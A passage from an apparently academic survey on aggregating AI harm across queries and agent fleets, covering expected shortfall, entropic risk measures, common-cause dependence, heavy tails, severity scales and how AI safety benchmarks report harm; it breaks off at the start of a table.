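Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply this reasoning to AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as moving money or changing records. They split harm the way banks split credit losses. A bank covers its expected loss through prices and provisions, and holds capital against unexpected loss, the distance from the mean to a high quantile. Similarly, an operator can budget for expected harm, but its safeguards must be strong enough for unexpected harm. Nagaraj and Lee argue that no reserve can serve as capital against irreversible harm, so the only remedy is to prevent the action.

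They estimate an agent's expected harm as a product of three factors:

probability of a harmful action × severity given harm × blast radius,

where the blast radius is how much the action can reach, such as the number of accounts. It is tempting to estimate the factors separately and multiply the averages. This fails if one event worsens all of them at once. In a simulation of a customer-service agent, an attack occurs in 3% of sessions. It raises the chance of a harmful financial action from 0.4% to 18% per step, lowers the share of the harm that can be undone from 85% to 25%, and multiplies the blast radius by 2.5.

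Multiplying the separate averages gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true mean in the simulation is $1,775. The 99.9% quantile is $373,084, or 210 times the true mean, and attacks account for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. The dependence is within a session and changes the mean, so an evaluator who reports only the mean still needs to know whether severity rises when harmful actions become more likely.

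Dependence across agents is the subject of their main theorem. They write the harm from agent k as

Lₖ = aₖMB + ξₖ.

B equals 1 if a common shock occurs, which has probability q, and 0 otherwise. M is the size of the shock and aₖ is agent k's exposure to it. The terms ξₖ are the agents' own harms. The theorem assumes that

- the average exposure approaches 1 as the fleet grows;
- the ξₖ are independent of each other and of B, with the same distribution, mean m and a finite variance;
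- q is at most 1 − p, where p is the level of ES.

The ES of the average harm per agent then approaches

Mq/(1 − p) + m,

while the expected harm approaches only Mq + m. The difference, Mqp/(1 − p), remains however many agents there are. If there is no common shock, ES approaches m, the mean.

The proof follows the same steps as the example. The agents' own harms average out to m, so the average harm approaches MB + m. ES is continuous enough to pass to this limit, and the ES of B is q/(1 − p) by the earlier formula for rare harms. With M = 0.0099, q = 0.01 and m = 0.0001, the formula gives 0.00208 per query, or 208,000 for 100 million queries. (The example isn't quite a case of the theorem, since the fault changes each query's harm probability instead of adding a fixed amount, but the limit is the same.)

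Nagaraj and Lee apply the theorem to an example with M = 1, q = 0.03 and m = 0.15, and state that all their parameters are illustrative. At the 95% level, the floor is 0.75 and the expected harm is 0.18. A simulation with 2,048 agents gives 0.752, which confirms the algebra but is not evidence about real agents. The theorem assumes a common shock and does not show that sharing a foundation model creates one. This is plausible, since a bad update or a widely effective jailbreak can reach every agent on the model, but how likely and how severe such shocks are is an open empirical question.

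A separate simulation in Nagaraj and Lee's first chapter gives a more moderate picture. A single agent needs $2,245 of capital-like protection at the 99% level. The figure falls to $153 per agent for 256 independent agents, and to $782 per agent for 256 agents on one model. Nagaraj and Lee describe the shared-model fleet as earning essentially no credit for diversification, but $782 is about 65% below the figure for a single agent. The failures of agents on one model are clearly related but not identical, so the fleet's risk lies between that of independent agents and that of agents that always fail together.

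### Agents that influence one another

Using different models does not remove every source of dependence. Nagaraj and Lee also consider agents that respond to their peers, so that each agent's harm includes a fraction r of the average harm of the others. A constant r multiplies the floor by 1/(1 − r), but without a common shock the average still settles at a fixed value. If r rises under stress, the average remains uncertain even when the agents share no model. In their example, r is normally 0.1 but rises to 0.6 in a stressed state with probability 3%. The average harm is 0.167 in the normal state and 0.375 in the stressed state, which gives an ES at 95% of 0.292 against a mean of 0.173.

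They assume that agents defer more to their peers under stress, but call this a conjecture. The early evidence they cite is partly reassuring. Hansen and Lee replayed a classic herding experiment with language models, which followed their own information in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for financial professionals. The experiment did not test whether this changes under stress.

A compromised agent can also compromise others. In the random network that Nagaraj and Lee study, outbreaks stay small if each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average. Above that threshold, an outbreak can reach a fixed share of the fleet, however large the fleet is. At an average of two, the share is about 80%. Harm that starts with a single agent can therefore have the same effect on total harm as a common cause.

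### The entropic measure of a total and of an average

For ES it makes no difference whether an evaluator measures the total and divides by n, or measures the average harm directly. For the entropic measure, which does not scale in proportion, the difference is enormous. As noted earlier, its value for the total of n independent copies of a harm is n times its value for one. Applied to the average, it equals

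(n/g) log E[exp(gX/n)],

which is the entropic measure of a single harm with g/n in place of g. Since the measure approaches the mean as its parameter goes to zero, a large n removes the aversion to severe harms.

*Robust Optimal Risk Sharing and Risk Premia in Expanding Pools* (Knispel, Laeven and Svindland, 2016) explains the contrast in terms of insurance. If n people share their total loss equally, each bears the average, and the extra charge for risk shrinks to zero. Under the entropic measure this charge is about gσ²/(2n), which falls faster than the 1/√n rate for ES. Without sharing, the charge per person stays constant. Dividing total AI harm by the number of queries does not share the harm among users. An injured user still bears the whole injury, so the average is a misleading input unless compensation actually spreads the loss.

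With g = 1 and the 100 million independent queries, the entropic measure of the total harm is about 17,200, or 1.72 times the mean. This ratio is the same for any number of queries. The entropic measure of the average harm per query exceeds the mean by less than one part in a hundred million.

Both versions handle the common cause poorly. The entropic measure of the total rises to about 1.7 million, and it would hardly change if the probability of the fault were 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ instead of 1%, because the exponential weight on a million harms far outweighs even a probability that small. The measure of the average, multiplied by n, is about 19,950, only 0.2% above the mean. To get a value between these, the evaluator must match g to the size of the total. The measure of the total is about 27,000 with g = 10⁻⁶ and about 540,000 with g = 10⁻⁵.

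Föllmer and Knispel also study a coherent version of the entropic measure. Instead of subtracting a penalty for relative entropy, it takes the highest expected harm over all probability models whose relative entropy to the original model is at most a fixed c. The square-root law holds again, with √(2c) in place of 2.06, because the limit c must be shared among all n harms, so each can change only a little. With a penalty, the added harm from making every query more dangerous and the penalty for doing so both grow in proportion to n, so the worst model can change each query as much when n is large as when it is small.

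### When one harm can dominate the total

Independence brings ES close to the mean only if there are enough severe harms to average out. If each of the 100 million independent queries in the example without the common cause also had a 1 in a billion chance of a catastrophe with a harm of 100,000, the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.1 and the mean total harm would be 20,000. But there would be almost a 10% chance of at least one catastrophe, so ES at 95% would be about 120,000, six times the mean. The square-root formula would give only 85,000. With 10 billion queries, the expected number of catastrophes would be ten, and ES would be about 1.35 times the mean.

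If severity has no upper limit, the excess of ES over the mean, per harm, can shrink even more slowly. Suppose the probability of a harm greater than x falls like x^(−1/ξ), where a larger ξ means a heavier tail. For ξ below 1/2, the variance is finite, and halving the excess per harm takes four times as many harms. For ξ between 1/2 and 1, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, and the excess per harm shrinks like n^(ξ−1), where n is the number of harms. At ξ = 0.8, halving it takes 32 times as many harms.

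When ξ is above 1, the mean is infinite and averaging increases the risk. *Distributionally Robust Inference for Extreme Value-at-Risk* (2019) shows that the average of n such losses grows like n^(ξ−1). *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (2024) proves a stronger result for Pareto distributions, a standard model of heavy tails. It shows that a more diversified portfolio of independent losses is more likely to exceed any given threshold. For example, suppose a loss exceeds x with probability 1/x for every x above 1. One such loss exceeds 20 with probability 5%, while the average of two exceeds 20 with probability 5.5%. VaR therefore rises with diversification. *Risk Concentration and Diversification* (2009) notes that ES does not have this problem because it is coherent, but ES is infinite for losses with an infinite mean, so it cannot be used to compare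 them.

Real harms are bounded because people and property are finite, so their mean is finite and averaging eventually works, but it may take too long to matter. If the losses in the last example are capped at one billion, the mean is about 22 and the standard deviation about 45,000. ES of the average at 95% then comes within 10% of the mean only after roughly two billion incidents. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) extends the results against diversification to some dependent losses and includes a version for bounded ones. A cap on severity therefore doesn't by itself justify relying on the law of large numbers.

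### What an evaluation has to report about dependence

Per-query estimates determine the expected total harm but barely constrain its tail. In every row below, each of 100 million queries has a harm probability of 1.99 in 10,000, so the expected total is 19,900.

| How the harms depend on each other | ES 95% | ES 99% | ES 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20,200 | 20,300 | 20,400 |
| Five models with equal traffic, each with its own 1% chance of the fault | 208,000 | 228,000 | 404,000 |
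| One model with a 1% chance of the fault | 208,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,002,000 |
| One model with a 0.1% chance of a fault about ten times as bad | 208,000 | 1,000,000 | 9,910,000 |
| All queries fail together | 398,000 | 1,990,000 | 19,900,000 |

The three middle rows have the same ES at 95%. Their faults are so rare that ES at this level depends only on the mean, as a dependence-neutral measure always does. An evaluator using this level would see no benefit from spreading traffic over five models, even though doing so cuts ES at 99% by more than three quarters.

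For each common cause they can identify, evaluators should therefore report both its probability and the harm rate if it occurs. Reporting only their product is not enough, as the two single-fault rows show. If the probability is unknown, the harm rate is still worth reporting, and developers can often measure it directly, for example by running the test suite with the safety filter switched off. Evaluators should also report how severe the harm is if the cause occurs, because an attack that makes harm more frequent may also make it worse.

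The evaluation should also list what the deployments share and how much traffic depends on each shared part. Nagaraj and Lee propose a register of the models, prompts, tools and credentials that agents have in common, and they would revalidate the whole fleet when a shared model gets a new version. For agents that exchange messages, the register would need to show which agents can instruct which others.

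Finally, evaluators should report how many separate states of the system they tested. A million queries to one version of a model in one week would produce about 100 harms, enough to estimate the ordinary harm rate to within about 10%. But those queries all share one draw of the common cause, and there is a 99% chance that they contain no sign of it. Forecasts of the worst query based on such a sample have the same problem. Evaluators also can't infer the type of dependence from total harm alone, because, as Nagaraj and Lee point out, a hidden common factor, contagion between agents, and imitation of peers can all produce the same pattern in the totals. To tell them apart, developers would have to vary the connections between agents, for instance by changing which ones can communicate and measuring whether their failures still coincide.

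## Can the mean be the right aggregate if severe harms are weighted first?

In the mean, a disaster a thousand times as large as an ordinary harm already counts a thousand times as much. An evaluator who thinks it should count for more can apply a risk measure such as ES or rescale the harms before averaging them. With an increasing convex severity scale s, the aggregate becomes the expected severity, E[s(X)]. This is still an average, so it combines across deployments as easily as the mean, but it can distinguish a rare disaster from frequent small harms with the same mean.

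### The case for averaging

In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, an option's value is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* discusses two types of argument for the theory, representation theorems and long-run arguments.

The best-known representation theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, starts from a person's preferences among lotteries. Suppose these preferences are complete, consistent and continuous, and also satisfy independence: if X is better than Y, then a coin toss between X and any third prospect Z is better than the same toss between Y and Z. Then each outcome can be assigned a utility so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For an evaluator, independence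 means that using the better of two models for half the traffic improves the overall result, whatever happens in the other half.

Long-run arguments rely on averages settling near the mean over many trials. These arguments are weakest for rare disasters, because a common cause or a single dominant harm can keep the average from settling. The representation theorem doesn't assume repeated trials, so it applies even to a one-time choice.

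The theorem supports taking the mean of utility, not of dollars or injuries. If the severity grades measure how bad each outcome is, then three models with the same mean grade are equally bad, and reducing the risk measure to the mean loses nothing of value. If the grades only count injuries, the evaluator needs a scale s that converts injuries into badness before taking the mean.

The mean is also additive, meaning that E[X + Y] = E[X] + E[Y] however X and Y depend on each other. A company can therefore total the expected harm of its deployments without knowing which failures coincide. Welfare economists use the same fact. *Assessing risky social situations* points out that the sum of people's expected utilities equals the expected value of their summed utilities. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a criterion that averages social utility over scenarios, and also respects each person's expected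 utility, must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

### How expected severity escapes the collapse

For every outcome, convexity of s gives

s(aX + (1 − a)Y) ≤ a s(X) + (1 − a) s(Y).

Taking expectations shows that expected severity is convex on random variables. It is also linear on distributions, because the expectation under a mixture is the weighted average of the expectations under its parts. The weighted average of the separate scores therefore equals the score of the pooled traffic.

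Acciaio and Svindland's theorem doesn't apply to expected severity. When the harm is certain to be c, the theorem requires a score of c, but expected severity gives s(c). Expected severity also isn't cash-additive, so it is not a risk measure as the earlier sections define it.

Wang and Wu show how much freedom this creates. Let ℓ(c) be the score of a certain harm c. A continuous score that is convex in both senses must satisfy

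ℓ(E[X]) ≤ ρ(X) ≤ E[ℓ(X)].

If ℓ(c) = c, both bounds equal the mean, so the risk measure collapses to it. If ℓ(c) = c², the bounds are 1 and 1,000 for the earlier disaster model, which causes a harm of 1,000 with probability 0.001. Expected severity always equals the upper bound.

With s(x) = x², the three models with equal mean harm score

- 1² = 1 for the steady model;
- 0.05 × 20² = 20 for the middle model;
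- 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000 for the disaster model.

A harm of size k with probability 1/k has a mean of 1 and a score of k. Unlike expected shortfall at a fixed level, this score keeps rising as the harm becomes larger and rarer.

Scores that are convex in both senses need not be linear on distributions. Wang and Wu's example is the larger of two expected severities, which an evaluator might use if two panels disagree about the scale. Suppose one panel scores a harm of x as 30x and the other as x². A deployment with a harm of 10 in half its sessions has expected severities of 150 and 50, so the evaluator reports 150. One with a harm of 100 in 5% of its sessions has 150 and 500, so the evaluator reports 500. Pooling the two deployments equally gives 150 and 275, for a reported score of 275. That is below 325, the average of the two deployments' reported scores, so averaging errs on the safe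 side here.

### What counts as one harm?

An evaluator can apply the scale to each deployment's harm and add the results, or add the harm first and apply the scale to the total. With a curved scale the two differ. For two deployments that each have a 5% chance of a harm of 100, squaring gives:

| How the failures coincide | Square each harm, then add | Add the harms, then square |
|---|---|---|
| Always together | 1,000 | 2,000 |
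| Independently | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| Never together | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The first method lets the evaluator add separate reports, but it can't detect a common cause. The second can, but the evaluator has to know how the failures depend on each other. Simple addition, which makes the mean attractive, therefore works only if the severity of each harm doesn't depend on the others. That assumption is reasonable for insults to individual users but poor for attacks on hospitals, where the second failure is worse because patients can no longer go elsewhere.

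### Converting the score back into harm

A score of 1,000 on the squared scale is hard to compare with a limit stated in injuries. The certainty equivalent, s⁻¹(E[s(X)]), converts the score back into injuries by giving the guaranteed harm with the same score. For squares, it is the square root of the expected square, or 1, 4.5 and 31.6 injuries for the three models.

Now a certain harm c scores c again, but the measure is no longer convex on distributions. Since s is convex and increasing, its inverse is concave, and applying that inverse to the expected value of s, which is linear in the distribution, gives a concave function. For example, if half the traffic always causes a harm of 100 and the other half is harmless, the separate certainty equivalents are 100 and 0, which average 50. The pooled certainty equivalent is √5,000, or about 70.7, whereas convexity would require at most 50. A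 different convex s would not help, because its certainty equivalent would still respect the convex order, and by the collapse theorem such a measure can be convex on distributions only if it is the mean.

The certainty equivalent need not be cash-additive, so adding a guaranteed harm of 10 may not raise it by 10. For the middle model, it rises from 4.5 to 11.8 rather than to 14.5. The measures that Blier-Wong and colleagues study are cash-additive, but like the certainty equivalent, they are concave on distributions.

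Converting expected severity to a certainty equivalent doesn't change the ranking, and the certainty equivalent is below a limit L exactly when the expected severity is below s(L). An evaluator can therefore pool and average on the severity scale and convert only the final figure.

### Who chooses the scale, and can anyone estimate the result?

The scale decides a great deal. The last column of this table adds a model that causes a harm of 20 in every session:

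| Severity scale | Steady | Middle | Disaster | Harm of 20 every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| x^1.1 | 1 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 27 |
| x^1.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 31.6 | 89 |
| x² | 1 | 20 | 1,000 | 400 |

The exponent determines whether the disaster model ranks better or worse than the last one, and the order reverses at about 1.77. A committee seems unlikely to agree on the exponent to even one decimal place.

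The reply is that other measures contain the same choice less visibly, in the level of ES or the parameter g. A severity scale at least lets people discuss concrete comparisons. Someone who accepts x² must agree that a one-in-a-million chance of a harm of 1,000 is as bad as a certain harm of 1, while under x the chance would have to be one in a thousand.

Large accidents may not deserve extra weight at all. *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984) discusses proposals that make the social cost of N deaths in one accident proportional to N^α, usually with α above 1. It draws on empirical studies to argue that using any function of N is insufficiently justified, partly because accidents are signals of future trouble. Similarly, a minor AI incident that exposes a fault in a widely used model may matter more than a larger one with an isolated cause. Extra weight also raises a moral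 difficulty, since under N² each death in an accident that kills 1,000 people counts a thousand times as much as a death on its own. A convex scale seems easier to defend when it represents identifiable further damage, such as overwhelmed emergency services, than when it depends only on the number of victims.

A more practical problem is that the weighted mean is hard to estimate. A test of 1,000 sessions has a 37% chance of missing the disaster model's harm, and the sample average is then zero on any scale with s(0) = 0. Convexity also makes the estimate depend on fewer observations. In the first section's example deployment, with a harm of 10 in 8% of months and 100 in 2%, the larger harm supplies 71% of the mean but 96% of the expected square. Any measure that responds to rare, severe harms has this problem, and a measure that ignores them is easier to estimate only because it leaves out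 what the evaluator wanted to know. Averaging does make it convenient to combine evidence. An evaluator can take the probability of a disaster from one source and its severity from another, multiply them, and add the result to what the tests found.

With heavy tails, the average may not be finite. Suppose the probability of a harm above x is x^(−1.5) for x above 1. The mean harm is 3, but the expected square is infinite, so squaring harms to give severe ones more weight makes the score infinite. If harm has a ceiling, the score is finite but depends heavily on the ceiling, and nobody knows where that is. The expected square is about 4,000 with a ceiling of one million and about 40,000 with a ceiling of 100 million, while the mean stays very close to 3. A scale that is quadratic up to some point and linear beyond it keeps the score finite whenever the mean harm is finite, and limits the influence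 of the most speculative harms. ES doesn't help when the mean harm is infinite, because ES is then infinite too.

### A limit on catastrophe

Some people want a strict limit on catastrophe, such as "the probability of a harm of 1,000 or more must stay below 1 in 10,000", with no exceptions for models that reduce ordinary harm. A single average can't express this rule. If harms are squared before averaging, a model that causes a harm of 30 in every session scores 900, and so does one that causes a harm of 1,000 with probability 0.0009 and no harm otherwise, although the second model's probability of severe harm is nine times the limit.

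Safety regulators apply such limits to FN-curves, which show how often accidents with at least n deaths occur. The curve should not cross a criterion line. In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) argue that these criteria are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. They prefer to minimise expected disutility, which is the same as expected severity.

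A simple example shows both faults. Suppose the limit requires that the probability of a harm of at least n never exceed 0.1/n. A model that causes harms of 10, 100 and 1,000 with probabilities 0.009, 0.0009 and 0.0001 passes. A model that causes only a harm of 100, with probability 0.0011, fails, although its mean harm is less than half as large and its expected squared harm is a tenth as large. Another oddity is that two deployments that each fail can pass when pooled. For example, a deployment that causes a harm of 10 with probability 0.012 fails, as does one that causes a harm of 1,000 with probability 0.00012, but a pool of the two in equal shares passes.

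The second fault comes from having several limits at once. The probability of exceeding one fixed threshold is an expectation, so two deployments that each break a limit on that probability still break it when pooled. Setting one clear limit and ranking the models that meet it by expected severity seems to satisfy the demand for a constraint with fewer drawbacks than a whole line of limits.

### Changing the weight of probabilities instead

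A convex scale treats all risk aversion as a judgment about how bad outcomes are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility gives an example of why this may be wrong. One person loves coffee but can't tolerate more than one cup. Another enjoys every cup equally but wants a guaranteed minimum. Both prefer one cup to a coin toss between none and two, and expected utility theory can explain both preferences only by valuing the second cup less than the first. Similarly, one evaluator may think the thousandth injury is worse than the first, while another thinks all injuries are equally bad but wants more protection in the worst scenarios.

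Rank-dependent theories keep these attitudes apart. Order the possible harms from the smallest, x₁, to the largest, xₙ. Restated for harms, the score is

s(x₁) + Σ w(P(X ≥ xᵢ)) × (s(xᵢ) − s(xᵢ₋₁)), summed from i = 2 to n,

where w rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. The scale s measures how bad each harm is, and w determines how much attention the worst outcomes receive. A concave w gives them extra weight. If w(p) = p, the formula is expected severity. In his 1987 dual theory, the economist Menahem Yaari kept s(x) = x and let w carry all the aversion to risk. ES at 95% belongs to that case, with w(p) equal to 20p up to a maximum of 1. Fröhlich and Williamson count Yaari, John Quiggin and the philosopher Lara Buchak among those who independently arrived at the family that finance calls spectral measures.

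Buchak defends the general version, risk-weighted expected utility, as a theory of rational choice. Her main evidence includes the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If getting nothing has utility 0, expected utility theory allows the first preference only if 0.10u($5m) > 0.11u($1m) and the second only if the reverse holds, so it can't allow both. Buchak's theory can. For example, suppose nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and the best fraction p of outcomes gets a weight of p². The preferred option then scores 0.02 against 0.0121 in the first pair, and 1 against 0.9901 in the second.

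The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* describes three possible responses to the Allais paradox: reject expected utility theory, call the preferences irrational, or redescribe the outcomes. Redescribing them could mean treating "nothing, after giving up a certain million" as worse than "nothing". *No escape from Allais* (Thoma and Weisberg, 2019) disputes whether Buchak's theory captures the paradox. It argues that the theory applies only in a "grand world", where outcomes include everything that matters to the person choosing, and that it struggles to produce the usual preferences there.

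Matthew Rabin's calibration result, reported in the encyclopedia, is another argument against relying on curvature alone. The result is that an expected-utility maximiser who rejects an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also reject an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large. On a severity scale, visible caution about small harms at every level would likewise imply absurd caution about large ones. A rank-dependent evaluator can be cautious about small gambles without curving s so sharply.

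The usual complaint is that these theories violate independence, as ES does in the following example. Suppose model F causes a harm of 12 in every session, while model G causes a harm of 100 in one session out of 200 and none otherwise. ES at 95% is 12 for F and 10 for G, so G is better. Now suppose an older system that always causes a harm of 10 handles half the traffic. ES is 12 with F on the other half and 14.5 with G, as in the earlier pass-or-fail example. Adding the same older system to both options has reversed their ranking.

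This causes problems when choices are made in stages. An evaluator who sets a policy before knowing where a session will go picks F for sessions that don't go to the older system. On learning that a session is one of these, the same evaluator prefers G. An evaluator who foresees this switch would rather not learn the routing, even if the information were free, because acting on it raises the overall ES from 12 to 14.5. (The average of the ES values after learning falls to 10, but the evaluator doesn't use that average to score the policy beforehand.) The encyclopedia lists such inconsistency over time, and the rejection of free information, among the main worries about such theories. An evaluator could avoid the switch by committing to the original policy, but would then knowingly use F after coming to prefer G.

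Buchak replies to the critics Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs that their arguments fail but reveal some drawbacks. One of Briggs's charges is that people who follow the theory lose a valuable tool for simplifying decisions. This matters especially here because, without independence, a team can't choose a model for its own deployment until it knows the harm in all the other deployments. A curved severity scale wouldn't restore independence, because the failure comes from w. The entropic measure, which is not spectral, does satisfy independence, because it ranks harms by E[exp(gX)], an expected severity. Blier-Wong and colleagues prove that, among the monotone measures they study, only the entropic measures and the mean satisfy independence under fair coin tosses.

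### Putting the aversion in one place or two

Aversion to disasters can go into the severity scale, the risk measure or both. The scores of the three models show what happens if an evaluator squares the harm and then applies ES:

| Score | Steady | Middle | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| ES 95% of harm | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Expected squared harm | 1 | 20 | 1,000 |
| ES 95% of squared harm | 1 | 400 | 20,000 |

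Adding ES multiplies the scores of the middle and disaster models by 20 and leaves the steady model at 1. The disaster model still scores 50 times as much as the middle one, so ES does not help distinguish the two rare harms. It penalizes rarity a second time, so that on the combined score a 5% chance of a harm of 20 is as bad as a certain harm of 20.

A severity scale and a risk measure can both be legitimate if they have different reasons behind them. The scale might reflect the extra damage that large harms do, while the risk measure reflects distrust of the estimated probabilities. If the same reason supports both, the evaluator counts severity twice. This can easily happen by accident, because much depends on how the graders arrived at their numbers. If they said what probability of a serious crime would be as bad as one certain insult, their grades already include their aversion to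 risk, and the evaluator should take the mean. If they said how many certain insults would be as bad as one certain crime, the grades describe only the outcomes, and the evaluator can still apply a risk measure. A grade of 10,000 looks the same in either case, so evaluators need to record which question the graders answered.

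## What changes when measured AI harm is summarised by its tail?

Few AI evaluations report the tail of measured harm, and those that do show smaller differences than the three invented models with equal means. When researchers ranked eleven real models by ES instead of the mean, only one neighbouring pair changed places. The change had more effect on how far apart the models seemed and on which kind of harm looked worst. Computing a useful tail requires recording how severe each harm was, which most safety tests don't do.

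### What evaluators report now

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 of them, or 79%, use the share of pass-or-fail outcomes as their main or only metric. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. AIR 2024, which Yu and colleagues praise for its coverage of regulatory risks, scores each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, but its main metric is the percentage of answers that score 1, which are the refusals.

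When an evaluation records only pass or fail, the tail of the harm distribution adds no information beyond the failure rate. Harm equals 1 when an answer fails and 0 otherwise, so its mean is the failure rate q. Since q determines the whole distribution, every law-invariant risk measure is a function of q. ES at 95% is 20q for failure rates up to 5% and 1 above that, so a model that fails 6% of the time gets the same score as one that fails 60% of the time. An evaluator could compute a failure rate for each query and look at the worst queries, but this would show which queries fail most often without measuring how serious the failures are.

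A binary verdict also hides partial improvements. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) compared human severity labels for prompts and their answers on a scale of safe, low, medium and high. The answer was less severe than the prompt in 61% of cases, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%. A test that only separates safe answers from harmful ones would miss a drop from high to low.

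Frameworks that do take severity into account tend to average it. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, equate AI risk with "the expected magnitude of harm" that a system's behaviour causes, or R = E[L], where L is the amount of harm. By this definition, the steady, middle and disaster models of the earlier sections are equally risky. Banerjee and Raju then divide the risk among datasets, hardware and models, and use the following test:

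R(data) + R(hardware) + R(model) ≤ B(data) + B(hardware) + B(model),

where each B is the budget for one component. Adding the risks suits the mean, whereas with ES the sum would only be an upper bound. The test also lets one component exceed its budget if another stays far enough below. CENTRY doesn't observe harm directly but infers a rating for each component from the system's behaviour, so someone still has to calibrate the ratings against actual harm.

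Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use a similar rule for nine kinds of cyberattack. They combine the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success to get "the expected level of annual economic damage". Experts give ranges for these factors, a simulation turns each expert's ranges into a distribution of results, and Murray and colleagues pool the distributions into a mixture. Their companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that the distributions represent the experts' uncertainty about the factors. Taking ES of the mixture, which is the "ES of the means" described earlier, would therefore guard against underestimating the expected damage, but not against an unusually bad year.

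Murray and colleagues describe AI developers' safety frameworks as built around "if-then scenarios", in which a test result above a capability threshold triggers certain safeguards. They object that this measures capability instead of risk. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) have assessors estimate both the likelihood and the severity of each scenario, in bands that can be up to a factor of ten wide. Yu and colleagues also want severity to count, and their example is another expected value. It combines benchmark failure rates with estimates of how common harmful requests are and how much each failure costs, to give an annual liability of roughly $10,000 for a medium-sized platform.

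### Equal mean severity, different chances of catastrophe

Expert surveys can provide a whole loss distribution where testing can't. Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025 (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). For each risk in their field, each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. After each round, the experts saw one another's estimates and reasons and could revise their own estimates.

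These are the five risks with the highest mean severity if nobody takes additional measures. The ES columns are calculated from the other two, with the levels treated as the numbers 1 to 5.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | ES 80% | ES 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 5.00 | 5 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 5.00 | 5 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 4.83 | 5 |
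| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 4.90 | 5 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 4.64 | 5 |

False information has almost the same mean severity as dangerous capabilities, but its chance of catastrophe is 40% lower. Expected shortfall (ES) at 95% doesn't show this difference either. The experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, so the worst 5% of outcomes are all catastrophic and every risk gets the top score of 5. MIT's summary page for the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, leads instead with the probability of catastrophe, which is at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

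Much of the contrast between the mean and the tail comes from how the severity levels are spaced. In money, "severe" starts at $100 million and "catastrophic" at $100 billion, a thousand times as much, yet the step between them counts the same as any other in the mean. This equal spacing compresses the largest harms, which is the opposite of what the convex severity scale in the previous section does. If each level counted at its lower limit in dollars, catastrophes would make up more than 99% of the expected loss for each of the five risks. The mean would then rank the risks by their chance of catastrophe and would agree with the tail.

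The experts also estimated the effect of pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards. Mean severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points for all the risks, but the chance of catastrophe fell less evenly. Competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities had the same mean severity before the safeguards. The chance of catastrophe dropped from 16.6% to 7% for competitive dynamics, but only from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities.

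The tail figures are also the least certain. The 95% interval is 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 12.0% to 21.6% for competitive dynamics. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as beliefs, not calibrated frequencies, and report that the experts disagreed most about catastrophes. The average doesn't show this disagreement, because a figure of 12.8% could come from a panel in which everyone says 12.8% or from one in which a fifth say 60% and the rest say 1%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how likely several catastrophes are to occur together, so the 24 distributions aren't enough to calculate the risk of the total harm.

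### How SHARP measures harm

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, applied ES to the answers of actual models. They put the same 901 socially sensitive prompts to eleven language models and collected one answer to each. Their scoring has four steps:

- Three judge models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) grade each answer without knowing which model wrote it. Fixed formulas turn each judge's grades into four scores from 0 to 1, for bias, fairness, ethics and epistemic reliability. The last of these concerns whether the answer is factually sound. Higher scores are worse.
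- For each of the four dimensions, the judges' scores x₁, x₂ and x₃ are combined into h = 0.2 × log[(exp(5x₁) + exp(5x₂) + exp(5x₃))/3].
- Each h becomes −log(1 − h + 0.000001), and the sum over the four dimensions is the answer's log-risk.
- The mean and ES at 95% of the log-risk, taken over the 901 prompts, summarise the model. The worst 5% are about 45 prompts.

The formula in the second step is the entropic measure with g = 5, applied to a score that is equally likely to come from any of the three judges. If two judges give 0 and one gives 1, the combined score is 0.78, while the average is 0.33. Disagreement between judges raises the combined score above the average, much as uncertainty about harm does.

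### Ranking by the mean and by ES

The table lists the models in order of mean log-risk. Abhishek and colleagues obtained the intervals by drawing 901 prompts with replacement from the original set, 10,000 times.

| Model | Mean | ES 95% | 95% interval for ES | ES / mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
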